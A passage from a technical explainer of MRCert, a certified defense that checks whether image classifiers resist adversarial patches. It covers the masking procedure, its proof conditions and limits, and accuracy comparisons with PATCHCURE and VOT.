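Larger patches still need larger masks, which lower the location-aware average precision. For the transformer before its special training, it falls from 51.2% for a patch covering 0.5% of the image to 38.0% for 2%, 19.7% for 8% and 6.2% for 32%.

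### Images that arrive already patched

All the certificates so far require a clean, labelled test image. When a deployed system receives a photograph of a traffic sign, the defender does not know the true label and may not have the clean original, so they cannot check two-mask correctness.

*MRCert* uses an idea from earlier work on image segmentation to try to determine, from the received image alone, whether the returned label is the one the clean original would get. The received image and its original differ only inside one patch, so some patch added to the received image would restore the original. If no single patch added to the received image can change the defense's label, the original must get that label too.

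Two things make this harder than certifying a clean test image.

Since the true label is unknown, the defender could require the prediction under every pair of masks to match the prediction on the unmasked image. However, this check rejects the images that matter most, those on which an attack has succeeded. If a patch changes the prediction for an image of a dog to "cat", the mask that covers the patch restores "dog", which doesn't match the unmasked prediction. The check then fails, even if PatchCleanser correctly returns "dog". *MRCert* proves that the check fails for every successful attack on an image that passed it when clean.

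The defense must also handle two patches, because the received image may already have one and the argument involves adding another anywhere on it. The label must stay the same for all the resulting images.

### Why MRCert uses up to four masks

MRCert's "type-specific masking" means that the number of masks depends on how many patches the image seems to contain. The defense tries four steps in order:

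1. If the unmasked prediction stays the same under every pair of masks, return it. The image is probably clean or has a harmless patch.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose prediction stays the same whichever two masks are added. Return that prediction. This step is meant for images with one harmful patch.
3. Otherwise, look for two different masks whose joint prediction stays the same whichever two masks are added. Return that prediction. This step is meant for two patches.
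4. If all of this fails, return the unmasked prediction.

An added mask may repeat one that is already on the image.

The theorem states that no single added patch can change the returned label if the received image meets at least one of two conditions:

- **Condition A:** The unmasked prediction stays the same under every combination of three masks.
- **Condition B:** There is a mask M whose prediction stays the same whichever three masks are added to it.

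Condition A is for clean images and condition B for attacked ones. The theorem also needs the masks to form a covering set.

To see why condition B involves four masks, suppose a dog picture arrives with a patch, mask M covers the patch, and the image meets condition B with the label "dog". Now suppose a second patch is added, and mask C covers it. Under M and C, the two-patch image is identical to the received image under the same masks. By condition B, the prediction is "dog" and stays "dog" when any two masks are added. So if no earlier step has returned a label, there is a correct pair for step 3 to find.

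Step 3 might first test a wrong pair, say two masks that leave both patches visible and give "cat". The test adds every possible pair of masks, including M and C, which remove the patches. With M and C added to the wrong pair, condition B guarantees the prediction "dog" under all four masks, so the "cat" pair fails the test. Steps 1 and 2 can't return a wrong label for the same reason.

A second theorem can be used before deployment to identify clean images that are safe in this sense. If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, every version of it with one allowed patch gets the same label and a certificate. *MRCert* calls such an image "round-trip certified".

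The paper gives two versions of the rule for issuing certificates, and only one supports this second theorem. The first theorem accepts either condition A or condition B, while the formal definition of the defense accepts only A if step 1 returned the label and only B if step 2 did.

Under the stricter version, an attacker might design a patch that leaves the prediction correct under every pair of masks but causes a mistake under some combination of three. Step 1 then returns the correct label, but the image gets no certificate because condition A fails, even though condition B holds. The attacker cannot change the label this way but can block a certificate that the theorem guarantees. Accepting either condition as sufficient for a certificate prevents this.

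### What a certificate on a received image covers

The guarantee assumes the received image is clean or carries one patch within the size limit. If it carries a larger patch or two patches, the original image may not be among those the theorem covers, and the defense could certify a wrong label.

A certificate also guarantees only the label the defense would give the clean original. If the defense mistakes a clean photograph of a wolf for a dog, a patched version can receive a certificate for "dog". An image without a certificate may be clean, attacked or hard to classify.

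Within these limits, MRCert's certificate holds for the particular image received, even under attack, which PatchCensor's check cannot guarantee.

*MRCert* argues that a defense with a fixed number of masks is "fundamentally unable" to certify patched images. This is true of the check it considers, but conditions A and B would also work for the two-patch version of PatchCleanser. That version treats every pair of masks as a single mask, including a mask paired with itself. Under condition B, applying the pair of M and C together with any other pair gives "dog". Under condition A, the same is true of C paired with itself. PatchCleanser's proof needs only one such pair to reject every wrong label. The new guarantee therefore comes from the two conditions on the predictions, and the four-step procedure is one of at least two ways to use them.

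### Results and the shape of the masks

MRCert uses a PATCHCURE transformer in which attention is limited to vertical strips in the first half of the network. The comparison includes PATCHCURE itself, with the same trained network, and VOT, a voting defense that shows its network one narrow strip of the image at a time. These are the results on clean ImageNet photographs:

| Patch side | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
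|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 16 pixels | PATCHCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | none |
| 16 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| 32 pixels | PATCHCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | none |
| 32 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

For a 32-pixel patch, MRCert guarantees both the correct label and a certificate after an attack for fewer than one photograph in six. This share, the round-trip certified accuracy, is higher on easier datasets with the same patch, at 66.7% on ImageNette and 28.2% on CIFAR-10.

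*MRCert* also tests 500 randomly chosen images from each dataset with actual adversarial patches, designed against the undefended network. Among the ImageNet images that fooled the network, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% at a patch size of 16 pixels and 24.8% at 32 pixels. PATCHCURE, checked against its unmasked prediction, certified none of these images, as the proof implies.

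However, PATCHCURE recovered the correct label more often, so it was the better choice in this test for a user who needs only the label. Over all 500 attacked ImageNet images, it was right on 67.6% with the smaller patch and 62.2% with the larger one, compared with 62.4% and 49.0% for MRCert.

Mask width explains much of the drop between the two patch sizes. Under PATCHCURE's rule, a 32-pixel patch requires a mask three tokens wide on a 14-column grid. Four such masks can hide 12 columns, or 86% of the image, and the classifier must still recognise the object. For a 16-pixel patch, each mask is two tokens wide, and four of them hide at most 57%. For a 48-pixel patch, each mask is four tokens wide, and four of them can hide the whole image, which is consistent with the paper's report that no image could be certified against two patches of that size.

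Training may account for some of the loss too, because the network saw images with only one or two masks during training.

Square masks would hide much less. Four of the 4×4-token masks in PATCHCURE's block version together hide at most a third of the image. *MRCert* rules this version out on the grounds that the masks would hide every receptive field, but that is inconsistent with the size of the masks.

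A better reason to avoid square masks is that they require many more predictions. Twelve strip positions give 793 sets of one to four masks, while 36 block positions give 66,711. With strips, certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per photograph.
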